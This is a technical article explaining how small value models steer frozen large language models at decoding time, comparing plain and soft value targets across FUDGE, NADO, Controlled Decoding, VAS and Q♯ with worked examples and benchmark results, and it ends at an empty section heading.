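# Steering large frozen language models with small value models

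## Frozen language models, rewards and value functions

Value-guided decoding methods change what a large language model writes without changing the model itself. As the answer grows, a second, much smaller model scores each possible continuation by predicting how well it will turn out, and these scores shift the large model's choices towards the better ones. The small model's name varies between papers (value model, value estimator, prefix scorer). Here, "guide" covers all of them, and "base model" means the large model that the guide steers. The open question is how small a guide can be and still be useful.

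### Tokens, prefixes and frozen weights

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the prompt and the answer so far, together called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives "clear" a probability of 0.2 and then a full stop a probability of 0.5, that two-token ending has a probability of 0.1.

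These probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Freezing a model means leaving its weights unchanged. A program can still change the text by altering the distribution after the model produces it and before the sampler draws from it. A guide acts at that point, so it needs far less access than retraining does. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, required only the base model's output probabilities, and a user of their method can swap in a larger base model as long as it splits text into the same tokens. Even a partial list of probabilities can be enough. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, steered GPT-3.5 through an OpenAI interface that disclosed the five most likely next tokens. An interface that returns only text is not enough, as *ExecTune* (2026) points out. That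 paper deals with a different technique, in which models also called "guides" write instructions into the large model's prompt.

### Rewards and the value of a prefix

A reward is a numerical score for a finished answer. It can come from a person, a program that checks a sum or runs code, or a reward model, which is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that classical reinforcement learning often gives a reward at every step, whereas language-model training usually gives one reward for the whole answer. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines reward this way, giving every token zero until the marker that ends the answer.

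Rewards are hard to use because they arrive only after the answer is finished. If a 400-token answer earns a reward of zero, the mistake may have come at token 30 or at token 390, and the reward is the same in both cases. One of Yang and Klein's experiments illustrates the problem. The model received the first line of a Shakespeare couplet and had to write a second line that scanned, rhymed and ended the sentence. For a first line ending in "fear", one successful completion ended with "pretty clear". The word "pretty" doesn't supply the rhyme, but it helps by putting "clear" on the tenth syllable. A checker that reads only finished lines cannot credit "pretty" for this.

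What the sampler needs is a number for unfinished text. One way to get it is to stop at a prefix, let the base model complete the answer ten times, and score the results. Each sampled completion is a rollout. If seven rollouts succeed and earn 1 while three fail and earn 0, the estimated value of the prefix is 0.7. In general, the plain value of a prefix is the average reward that a given model earns when it writes the rest:

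V(prefix) = E[reward of the finished answer], with the rest of the answer drawn from the base model.

Ten rollouts give only a rough estimate of a prefix's value. If the true value is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14, so a second batch of ten could easily produce six or eight successes. Han and colleagues still compared their guides' predictions with averages of ten rollouts, which is reasonable when the errors average out over many prefixes.

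Values can be used to choose the next token. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two tokens after the prefix above, and its completions succeed nine times in ten after the first token and five times in ten after the second. The two longer prefixes then have values of 0.9 and 0.5. The value of a prefix is always the probability-weighted average of the values one token later, so the shorter prefix has a value of 0.7, and choosing the first token raises the chance of success by 0.2. Estimating these values with rollouts would take an impractical amount of computation. Ten rollouts for each of 20 candidate tokens, at each of 400 positions, comes to 80,000 completions for a single answer. A guide predicts the values instead.

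The value of a prefix depends on both the prefix and the model that continues it, and does not measure correctness. Lambert distinguishes value functions from process reward models, which score whether each reasoning step is right. A prefix that contains a mistake can still have a high value if the base model usually catches its own mistakes, and a correct prefix can have a low value if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

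### Two established ways to raise reward

The simplest way to steer a frozen model with a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N complete answers, scores them all and keeps the best. It needs no training beyond that of the reward model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which best-of-N matched or beat more elaborate methods at the same distance from the base model. The paper also proves that its win rate, the chance that the chosen answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the base model, is at most N/(N+1), or 80% for four samples. This limit holds because the best of N+1 independent draws is equally likely to be any of them.

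Best-of-N uses N answers' worth of computation for every answer it delivers, and the user sees nothing until the last candidate is complete. It also works only if the base model sometimes produces a good answer. At a success rate of 70%, four samples contain at least one success 99% of the time, but at 1%, even 128 samples contain one only 72% of the time. In the couplet experiment, the base model, GPT2-Medium, had a success rate of 0 on 154 first lines, so best-of-N would have few, if any, successful couplets to choose from.

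The other way is to change the weights by reinforcement learning. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this, the model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring answers more probable while limiting the size of each step. The retrained model needs no more compute per answer than the original, but training it takes a lot of memory. Lambert counts three copies of the language model: the one being trained, a reference copy of the starting point, and a value function, which is another copy that predicts reward from each prefix. A later algorithm, GRPO, replaces the value function with a comparison of several answers to the same prompt.

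Lambert quotes the developers of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights), who extended its reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. That figure covers one successful run, and Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe takes 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs.

PPO's value function is similar to a guide but harder to learn. It must predict the rewards of a model that changes with every update, using on-policy data, which are samples from the current model. Han and colleagues suspect that this circularity is why PPO often falls short of best-of-N, and a frozen base model removes it because the prediction target stays fixed. Their evidence is suggestive at best. They tried three PPO codebases and more than 20 settings on a dialogue dataset and found training unstable throughout, which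 shows that PPO is fragile but not how well it performs when training succeeds. Lambert is much more favorable, saying that reinforcement learning keeps winning out over simpler methods in practice. For a guide, the on-policy data are samples from the base model, steered or not, since that is the text it will score.

### Why departure from the base model carries a penalty

Any method that raises reward moves the model's output away from what the base model would have written. The usual measure of the move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

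KL(steered ‖ base) = Σ steered(y) · ln[steered(y) / base(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows quickly when the steered model favours answers that the base model finds improbable. Most methods in the field aim at a compromise: maximise the average reward minus η times the KL divergence, where η is the price of departure. The exact solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(β · reward), with β = 1/η, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The factor β is the guidance strength. (Lambert and Beirami and colleagues use the letter β for the price itself, so a large β in their formulas keeps the model close to its starting point.) Applying this rule exactly one token at a time calls for a different average from the plain value, the soft value.

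In a toy case from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely answers, one worth 0 and one worth 1. A guidance strength of 2 raises the better answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.88, at a KL divergence of 0.33. A strength of 4 raises it to 0.98, at a divergence of 0.60. Best-of-2 gives a probability of 0.75 and a divergence of 0.13. For years researchers had computed the divergence of best-of-N as ln N − (N−1)/N, which would be 0.19 here, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In this example, the formula grows without limit as N increases, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

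One reason to penalise a method for moving far from the frozen model is that the reward only approximates what people want, and hard optimisation exploits the places where the two differ. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they trained a language model against the first reward model, its gains stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 samples. Han and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded concise summaries. PPO reached a higher reward than their method, but GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred their method's summaries in 56% of direct comparisons. Mudgal and colleagues restrict their comparisons to divergences below 10 because steered models overfit the reward badly beyond that.

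The other reason is that the base model has abilities worth keeping. In work that Lambert reviews, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model's KL divergence from the original closely predicted how much of its old skills it lost after further training (R² = 0.96). A guide cannot cause this kind of forgetting because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the base model exactly. But while it is on, a strong guide can push the text just as far from what the base model does well.

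### From FUDGE to Value Augmented Sampling

The idea took its present form in about three years. For FUDGE, Yang and Klein trained light classifiers to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality, and multiplied the base model's probabilities by the classifier's. On the couplets, this raised GPT2-Medium's success rate from 0 to 0.44, while a version with retrained weights reached 0.21. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (NADO; Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) started from any yes-or-no check on a whole text and trained the guide on the base model's own samples. Meng, Peng and colleagues objected that FUDGE's classifiers learned from text unlike the base model's, though this isn't true of the couplet classifiers, which learned from ten million samples of GPT2-Medium. Controlled Decoding, first released by Mudgal and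 colleagues in 2023, replaced the yes-or-no check with any numerical reward and connected the method to the KL-penalised objective. Han and colleagues independently developed much the same method in 2024. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses Controlled Decoding as a baseline on models of roughly four to eight billion parameters. Its own value estimator is a three-layer network that takes the base model's internal state as input, so it would not work through an API.

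### Can a small guide steer a much larger model?

The most useful version of the idea would be a guide of about one billion parameters, trained once, that steers a 70-billion-parameter base model or one that users can reach only through an API. If computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, a one-billion-parameter guide that scores 20 candidate tokens at each step adds 20 units of computation to the 70-billion-parameter model's 70, an increase of under 30%. Best-of-128 would take more than a hundred times as much computation as a single answer. A guide as large as the base model would lose most of this advantage, because scoring 20 candidates would multiply the computation per token by 21.

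A small model might be able to guide a large one, because judging text may be easier than writing it. It is easier in the couplet task, where a short program with a pronouncing dictionary can check metre and rhyme, while GPT2-Medium failed every time. Some direct evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who used a one-billion-parameter guide to steer a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 picked the steered answers over the unsteered ones 68% of the time. A guide of the same size also improved GPT-3.5's use of a home-search tool.

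But a ratio of one to seven is far from one to seventy, and in the Llama experiment results got worse as the guide shrank. A more basic doubt is that a guide has to do more than judge finished text. It has to predict how a particular model will continue, which depends on that model's skill. A half-finished proof might be worth 0.7 if a seventy-billion-parameter model is completing it and 0.1 if a model the guide's own size is. A small guide has to estimate the larger model's chance of success, but it may not follow the argument well enough to tell which approaches are promising.

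## What the small model has to predict

A guide's score can estimate either the plain value or the soft value. Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling (VAS, the method of Han and colleagues) use the plain value, which is the average reward of the base model's completions. The KL-penalised objective requires the soft value, an average that gives far more weight to the best completions. The two values can rank the same pair of tokens in opposite orders. In experiments, the method built on the soft value has beaten the plain value by only a point or two of accuracy. The two approaches differ more clearly in how far the text moves from the base model.

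### From whole answers to single tokens

The KL-penalised objective goes back at least to *Sequence Tutor* (2016). With r(y) for the reward of a complete answer y, its exact solution is

best(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/η) / Z, with Z = E[exp(r/η)] over the base model's answers.

To see why nothing beats it, take logarithms. This gives r(y) = η ln[best(y)/base(y)] + η ln Z. Putting this expression into the objective, where the average runs over the steered model's answers, cancels the base probabilities and leaves

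E[r(y)] − η · KL(steered ‖ base) = η ln Z − η · KL(steered ‖ best).

The term η ln Z is the same for every steered model, and the remaining KL divergence is zero only when the steered model matches the best distribution exactly. Zhang (2026) gives the result in this form in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) points out that, by the same identity, a model steered by the wrong rule falls short of the highest possible score by exactly η times its KL divergence from the best distribution.

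A sampler needs next-token probabilities, and the distribution over whole answers determines them. The probability of a token after a prefix is the total probability of all answers that begin with the prefix and that token, divided by the total for all answers that begin with the prefix. For the best distribution this works out as

best(token | prefix) = base(token | prefix) · E[exp(r/η) | prefix + token] / E[exp(r/η) | prefix],

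where both averages run over the base model's completions. The soft value of a prefix is η ln E[exp(r/η) | prefix]. Writing Q for the soft value after the new token, the rule becomes

best(token | prefix) ∝ base(token | prefix) · exp(Q/η).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the probabilities. The sampler therefore needs only the base model's output and the guide's prediction of Q for each candidate.

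### Why the base model's own completions are enough

It may seem odd that the formula uses completions from the unsteered base model, when steering will affect every later token as well. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯* (pronounced "Q-sharp"), explain this by working backwards from the end of the answer. The soft value of a finished answer is its reward. One token earlier, the best achievable score, counting both the reward and the KL penalty, is

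V(prefix) = η ln Σ base(token | prefix) · exp(V(prefix + token)/η).

Dividing by η and taking exponentials shows that exp(V/η) at a prefix is the base model's average of exp(V/η) one token later. Repeating the step until the answer ends gives the average of exp(r/η) over complete rollouts, which is Theorem 2.2 of Zhou and colleagues. The soft value is the best net score that steering could earn from the prefix onwards, but it can be computed from rollouts without any steering. The per-token KL penalties add up to the penalty on the whole answer, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes, so working token by token does not change the objective. Zhou and colleagues credit the theorem to earlier work, starting in 2018, and contribute a method for learning the soft value with a proof that the method converges.

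The argument assumes that adding a token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix. This holds for ordinary text but can fail for agents that call outside tools. Suppose a search tool finds the necessary fact half the time, and the answer earns a reward of 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Steering cannot change how often the search succeeds, so calling the tool is worth 0.5. With η = 0.1, the rollout formula would give 0.93, because it treats the search result as something the steered model can choose. Zhang therefore restricts some results to tools whose output depends only on the text so far.

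### The plain value and the one-token objective

Mudgal and colleagues use an objective that they note is more restrictive than the whole-answer one. At each prefix, it measures how much the next token raises the average reward if the base model writes everything after it, minus the KL divergence of that single token's distribution. The distribution that maximizes this objective is proportional to base(token | prefix) · exp(V/η), where V is the plain value after the token. Their proof is correct for this objective.

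Controlled Decoding applies the rule at every token, but each score predicts the outcome if the base model writes the rest alone, when the guide will keep steering. In the earlier example, the two tokens each have a base probability of 0.5, and the base model goes on to succeed 90% of the time after one and 50% after the other. At η = 0.1, steering with the plain value makes the 90% token 55 times as likely as the other. With the soft value it is only 1.8 times as likely, because a well-steered model would almost always succeed after either token and would only have to depart a little further from the base model after the weaker one. The KL divergence of this single choice is 0.60 under the plain value and 0.04 under the soft value.

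Later papers do not always distinguish the two. *Collab* (2025) accurately describes the value in Controlled Decoding as an approximation to an optimal value that is unavailable in practice. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) puts "expected future reward" directly into the solution of the whole-answer problem. *Length Value Model* (2026), which steers models towards shorter answers, avoids the confusion by stating its objective for one decoding step at a time.

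### The step that fails in VAS's proof

Han and colleagues also claim, in their Proposition 3.1, that the same rule solves the whole-answer problem of maximising the average reward while keeping the KL divergence from the base model under a limit. Their proof begins soundly, using a standard result called the performance difference lemma to write the steered model's gain in reward as a sum over tokens. Each term is the amount by which a token raises the plain value, averaged over the prefixes that the steered model reaches.

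The next step in the proof takes a single position and sets the derivative with respect to a token's probability to zero. This step is wrong because making a token more likely changes which prefixes the steered model reaches later, and the derivative omits the resulting changes to every later term in the sum. The derivative of the KL term is incomplete in a similar way. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that the gradient of the whole-answer divergence includes both the effect on the current token and an effect on the divergence at all later positions. The VAS derivation also imposes a separate KL limit at each prefix, although the problem it is meant to solve has a single limit for the whole answer.

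Multiplying the plain-value rule along a complete answer shows exactly what the error does. It is convenient to score each token by the change in plain value that it brings, which leaves the probabilities as they were. These changes add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt, so the product contains the correct factor, exp(r(y)/η). But each step also divides by a rescaling constant,

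z(prefix) = E[exp((V after the next token − V now)/η)],

with the average over the base model's next tokens. The plain-value rule therefore gives

plain(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(r(y)/η) / [z(prefix 1) · z(prefix 2) · …].

As Zhang points out, the two rules agree only if this product of constants is the same for every answer. The product usually differs between answers. The constant z is always at least 1, and it is large at prefixes where the next token strongly affects the outcome. Plain-value guidance therefore gives too little probability to answers that pass through such prefixes, even when those answers turn out well.

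### A tree with two branches

Zhou and colleagues give a small example where this matters. The base model first goes left or right. Going left always earns a reward of 0.1. After going right, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise earns 0, so the plain value of going right is 0.05. Suppose the base model chooses each side half the time, and η = 0.1.

The plain value gives left a weight of exp(0.1/0.1) = 2.72 and right a weight of exp(0.05/0.1) = 1.65, so the steered model goes left 62% of the time. The soft value gives right a weight of 0.05 · exp(10) + 0.95, or about 1,102, and left the same 2.72, so the steered model goes right 99.75% of the time. Once on the right, the model reaches the reward of 1 more than 99.9% of the time with either value, since the plain and soft values of a finished answer are the same. The plain value is lower for right than for left because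 it is calculated as if the guide will not help with the second choice. The rescaling constant z is about 669 on the right, and steering with the plain value divides the weight of the best answer in the tree by that factor.

The soft-value rule earns an average reward of 0.997 at a KL divergence of 3.65, for a net score of 0.63. The plain-value rule earns 0.44 at a divergence of 1.16, for a net score of 0.32. Lowering η makes the plain-value rule worse, because it goes left more often and its average reward falls toward 0.1.

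Zhou and colleagues also use the tree to argue that the plain value can lead to a larger KL divergence from the base model. As η approaches zero, they give the divergence as ln(1/p) for each method, where p is the base probability of the side the method chooses. This counts only the first choice. After going right, selecting the reward of 1 adds another ln 20, or about 3.0. The plain value therefore ends up further from the base model only if the base model goes right more than 20 times as often as it goes left. Their conclusion holds for such trees, but when the base model is equally likely to go left or right, the plain value stays closer to it and earns less reward.

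When η is large compared with the spread of the rewards, the choice of target hardly matters. Expanding the soft value in powers of 1/η gives

soft value = mean reward + variance/(2η) + smaller terms.

The mean is the plain value. The variance term adds a bonus for uncertain prefixes, where steering can change the outcome, and this bonus shrinks as the penalty for departing from the base model grows. If all the candidate tokens have the same variance, the bonus cancels out. For the right branch, the mean is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0475.

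| η | Soft value of going right | Mean + variance/(2η) | Chance of going right, plain value | Chance of going right, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 48.8% | 49.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 45.8% | 62.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 37.8% | 99.75% |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 26.9% | over 99.99% |

At η = 1 the two rules nearly agree, and both lean slightly left. Left is the better choice whenever η is above about 0.73, because the KL penalty for finding the reward on the right is then larger than the reward gained. The two-term expansion explains why the targets agree at high η, but it is already inaccurate at η = 0.3, so it does not give a usable correction at low η.

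### Yes-or-no rewards and NADO

For one important kind of reward, the exact rule predates both Controlled Decoding and VAS. NADO's yes-or-no check, which Meng and colleagues call an oracle, returns 1 for a finished text that passes and 0 for one that fails. Let R(prefix) be the chance that the base model's completion of a prefix passes. They look for the distribution closest to the base model that never fails the test, and the answer is to discard every failing text and rescale the rest:

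best(y) = base(y) · oracle(y) / R(prompt).

The corresponding rule for tokens is

best(token | prefix) = base(token | prefix) · R(prefix + token) / R(prefix).

Multiplying this rule over every token in an answer confirms it, because each R in a numerator cancels the same R in the next denominator, leaving oracle(y)/R(prompt). This is the only token rule that works, since a distribution over whole texts determines all of its next-token probabilities. In the example with success rates of 90% and 50%, R is 0.7 before the choice, and the rule gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36.

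This is the soft-value rule in the limit as η approaches zero. With a reward of 0 or 1, the average of exp(r/η) is 1 + R · (exp(1/η) − 1). As η shrinks, exp(1/η) grows without bound and the leading 1 becomes negligible, so the ratio of two such averages approaches the ratio of the two values of R. For the same two tokens at η = 0.1, the soft-value rule agrees with NADO to three decimal places.

Meng and colleagues also handle softer constraints, such as passing the test 99% of the time instead of always. Their method weights passing texts by one constant and failing texts by another, which is the soft-value rule at a finite η, with exp(1/η) equal to the ratio of the constants. If the base model passes 70% of the time and the target is 99%, the ratio is about 42 and η is about 0.27. Their derivation mistakenly writes the divergence as KL(base ‖ steered), which is infinite if the steered model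 rules out any text that the base model might produce. Their solution is correct for KL(steered ‖ base), the direction in the reward objective.

If a FUDGE classifier estimates the base model's success rate exactly, FUDGE and NADO use the same rule. So for yes-or-no rewards, the older methods already had the form that the whole-answer objective requires. Controlled Decoding and VAS take the exponential of an average, but the exact rule requires the average of an exponential.

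With a 0/1 reward, a guide that learns the success probability works with either rule, and only the formula that turns its prediction into a weight changes. The formulas differ in their sensitivity to the guide's errors. Suppose a guide predicts 0.01 where the truth is 0.001. At η = 0.1, this error multiplies the token's weight by 9.6 under the soft value but only by 1.09 under the plain value. Mistaking a probability of 0.5 for 0.9 changes the weight by a factor of only 1.8 under the soft value but 55 under the plain value. Estimating the soft value requires good relative accuracy at prefixes where success is rare, which small samples do not provide. On the right branch of the tree, ten rollouts all fail 60% of the time, giving an estimated soft value of 0 when the truth is 0.70. A single success among the ten would give 0.77.

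Meng and colleagues prove a bound on how much such errors can accumulate. If every predicted success rate is within a factor δ of the truth, the KL divergence of the best distribution from the steered one is below (2L + 2) · ln δ for an answer of L tokens. With errors of 1%, this limit is about 8 for a 400-token answer. If the predictions are also consistent, meaning each equals the probability-weighted average of the predictions one token later, the limit falls to 2 · ln δ for any length, or 0.02 with the same 1% errors. Zhou and colleagues' convergence proof likewise gives weaker guarantees where the base model seldom succeeds.

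With other kinds of reward, the mean is not enough, because two prefixes with the same mean reward can have very different soft values. To estimate the soft value, a guide has to predict either the mean of exp(r/η), which ties it to one value of η, or the whole distribution of rewards, which determines the soft value for any η. Zhou and colleagues chose the distribution, so users can change the guidance strength without retraining the guide.

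### What happened on eight-billion-parameter models

Zhou and colleagues compared the two targets on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The base models were the instruction-tuned, eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The guide for their method started from a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, usually with η = 0.1. They tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on a 500-problem sample of MATH, which comes from high-school competitions. Accuracy is the share of problems solved with one sampled answer each.

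| Test and base model | Unguided | Plain value | Soft value | KL, plain value | KL, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

On GSM8K with Llama 3, the plain value raised accuracy by 8.7 points and the soft value raised it by 9.3. The soft value was ahead in all four rows, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. It was also ahead in all four when the researchers sampled eight answers per problem and took the most common one, with the largest gap on MATH with Llama 3 (37.9% against 34.3%). With 500 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, though the comparison is somewhat more precise because both methods were tested on the same problems. The soft value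 probably has a small real advantage, but no single row is enough to establish it.

The difference in KL divergence is much larger. The plain value moved the models two to three times as far from their original output. On MATH with Llama 3, accuracy still ended half a point below the unguided model's.

Zhou and colleagues then varied η on held-out GSM8K problems, which guards against one method looking worse only because of its setting. Both methods became more accurate as they moved further from the base model, but the soft value was more accurate at a given divergence. As η was lowered, the divergence under the plain value rose sharply and its accuracy eventually fell below the unguided model's, while the soft value was much more stable.

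This behaviour follows from the formulas. With a 0/1 reward and exact predictions, the soft-value rule approaches NADO's rule as η falls, and its KL divergence on a prompt never exceeds ln(1/R(prompt)). For a problem that the base model solves 30% of the time, that limit is 1.2. The plain-value rule has no such limit. At low η it takes the highest-scoring token every time, even when the runner-up is almost as good, and this adds to the KL divergence at every position. An imperfect guide makes this worse, because tiny errors in its scores can determine which token the rule takes.

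### Star graphs

The other comparison used a path-finding puzzle. A star graph has several paths leading from a central node, and the model must write out the path from the centre to a given goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model to pick a first step at random and follow that path to its end, so with d paths it is right 1/d of the time. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 such graphs and used another 200,000 to try to correct this shortcut.

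Guides with either target brought accuracy close to 100%. Two methods that retrain the model's weights, REINFORCE and RPO, stayed at 1/d or below, and a third, DPO, fell to zero in some settings. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is hard to unlearn once it is in the weights. A guide can leave the shortcut in place and correct only the first step.

The theory predicts this tie between the targets. The base model's completions almost always succeed after a correct first step and almost never after a wrong one, so the variance after that step is close to zero and the plain and soft values coincide. The puzzle was also easy for the guides because their training data included a correct path for every graph, labelled as correct, so they did not depend on the base model to find one.

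### How much the flaw costs

In these experiments, the choice of target changes accuracy by about two points at most, and even that figure may overstate its effect. Besides using a different target from Controlled Decoding and VAS, Q♯ trains the guide with a classification loss instead of squared error and adds a second round of samples, drawn with the guide switched on. In separate tests on held-out GSM8K problems, the loss added 0.9 points and the second round 1.2, each more than the 0.6-point gap between the methods on the GSM8K test. On MATH with Llama 3.1, they added 2.0 and 1.1 points, compared with a gap of 1.4. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the plain-value baseline also had these improvements. A cleaner test would apply both formulas to the predictions of one trained guide, which a 0/1 reward allows without extra training.

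*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) offers another hint that the order of averaging matters less in practice than in theory. The paper trains a guide on preferences between answers and derives the soft value for that case. But in the implementation, the guide predicts an average win rate and the exponential is applied afterwards, much as in the plain-value rule. The paper still reports results comparable to Q♯.

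Errors in the guide's predictions reduce accuracy much more than the choice of target does. With perfect predictions and η = 0.1, the soft-value rule would solve a problem more than 99% of the time even if the base model alone solved it once in a hundred attempts. On GSM8K, the most common of eight unguided Llama 3 answers was correct for 85.8% of problems, so the base model can solve at least that share some of the time. The guided model reached 78.4%, a shortfall of at least seven points that a better target could not remove.

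The extra KL divergence is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in every row of the comparison and follows from the formula. It matters most when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, which these experiments did not test because their answers could be checked. Choosing η carefully can limit the damage from using the plain value, though the sweep suggests that the safe range is narrow. With a 0/1 reward, there is little reason to use the plain value, since the exact rule uses the same prediction and takes no more compute.

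## How the predictions change the large model's output

A guide only produces numbers, so guided sampling requires a rule for using them to choose text. The most common rule multiplies each candidate token's probability by a factor that grows with the token's predicted value. Other rules choose between longer chunks of text, apply guidance at only some positions, or remove tokens that the guide scores as unsafe. The choice of rule largely determines how much computation guidance requires and whether it can work through a commercial interface.

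### One decoding step

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, far too many for a guide to score at every step. Han and colleagues therefore score only the k tokens that the base model finds most likely, often 20. One step of VAS goes as follows:

1. The base model reads the prefix and assigns a probability to every token.
2. The guide reads the prefix with each of the top k tokens added in turn, and predicts a value for each version.
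3. The sampler multiplies the probability of each of these tokens by exp(β × value).
4. It multiplies the probability of every other token by exp(β × the average of the k values).
5. It rescales the results to add up to one, draws a token and adds it to the prefix.

Suppose the reward favours positive film reviews, the prefix is "The film was", k is 3 and β is 4.

| Next token | Base probability | Value | Factor | New probability |
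|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 50% | 0.5 | 7.4 | 31% |
| moving | 30% | 0.8 | 24.5 | 61% |
| bad | 10% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2% |
| all others | 10% | 0.5 (average) | 7.4 | 6% |

When Han and colleagues skipped the fourth step and left the other tokens' probabilities unmultiplied, results on a summarisation task became considerably worse, probably because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. In the example, leaving out the average would cut the share of "all others" from 6% to 0.9%. If the reward scale started one unit lower, so that the three values were −0.5, −0.2 and −0.8, leaving it out would instead raise that share to 33%, and the sampler would draw an unscored token a third of the time. With the average included, shifting the scale doesn't change any token's probability.

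The guide could instead read the prefix once and output a score for every token in the vocabulary, which would take less compute. Han and colleagues tried this and found that tokens that seldom appear in the training samples received more or less arbitrary scores. Restricting the choice to the top k helped a lot, and the exact k made little difference up to about 2,000, after which performance fell. Even their best version did not match a guide that reads each candidate. Zhou and colleagues saw a smaller gap of about one point of accuracy (82.3% against 81.4% on held-out GSM8K problems, and 67.4% against 66.4% on MATH). Both groups chose the guide that reads each candidate, which requires k readings per token.

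### Scoring 20 candidates in one pass

In preliminary tests, Zhou and colleagues found that scoring the top 20 tokens worked about as well as scoring all of them. They also score all 20 in one run of the guide. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes each token using the tokens before it, and a table called the attention mask controls which of those tokens it can use. Zhou and colleagues place the 20 candidates side by side after the prefix and set the mask so that the guide processes each candidate using the prefix but none of the other candidates. The guide's output for each candidate is then exactly what it would be if that candidate alone had followed the prefix.

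The mask reduces memory traffic. To run a model, a processor has to fetch all its weights from memory, and with the mask it fetches the guide's weights once per step instead of 20 times. The guide still processes 20 tokens, so the mask doesn't remove the arithmetic.

### Choosing between chunks

Mudgal and colleagues also tested a rule that leaves the token probabilities unchanged. The base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the guide scores the K longer prefixes, and the program keeps the best one. It then repeats this from the new prefix until it selects a continuation that ends the answer. If M covers the whole answer, this is best-of-N with the guide scoring the answers.

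The best result came from a test in which the reward was the length of the reply. With K = 6, blockwise search matched best-of-50 in both average length and KL divergence. This is plausible because the number of possible combinations multiplies with each selection. For example, choosing among six chunks at three successive points covers 216 possible routes in principle, although the base model writes only 18 chunks.

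Length is an easy reward to predict, though. On helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger language model, blockwise search did much better than token-by-token reweighting, which barely improved on the retraining methods. But blockwise search did worse than best-of-N at the same divergence, and also did worse on summaries of Reddit posts. Part of the reason is probably that the guide is less accurate than the reward model, which best-of-N uses to score finished answers. On held-out pairs of answers, the reward model agreed with the human preference 71% of the time and the guide only 63%.

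Another test applied blockwise search to a model already improved with DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. With K = 8, the search did about as well on this model as it did with K = 32 on the original, at the same total divergence. With K = 4, it only matched best-of-4 on the same DPO model.

A short chunk length M gives the guide more chances to correct the answer and lets the user see text after M tokens instead of waiting for the end. But every selection moves the output further from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues apply the best-of-N bound on divergence to each chunk, which gives 0.96 per chunk for K = 6. The bound for a 96-token answer is therefore 2.9 with three 32-token chunks and 11.5 with 12 eight-token chunks. Short chunks also give the guide less new text to judge. Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter chunks generally gave a lower win rate at the same divergence.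 They didn't test chunks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-N would disappear.

Chunks also make it easier to pair models with different vocabularies. A chunk is ordinary text, which the guide can split into its own tokens before scoring it. Reweighting needs a score for each of the base model's tokens, and one of these may be a fragment such as "unh" that the guide's vocabulary would never produce. Converting to text and back is still possible, and Han and colleagues paired a Pythia guide with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, whose vocabularies differ from Pythia's. But the guide then has to score an awkward fragment at almost every step, and the 20 candidates are harder to score in one masked pass. With chunks, the problem arises at most once every M tokens. Some later methods keep several partial answers at once and score the chunks with a pair of small language models.

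### Steering at selected positions

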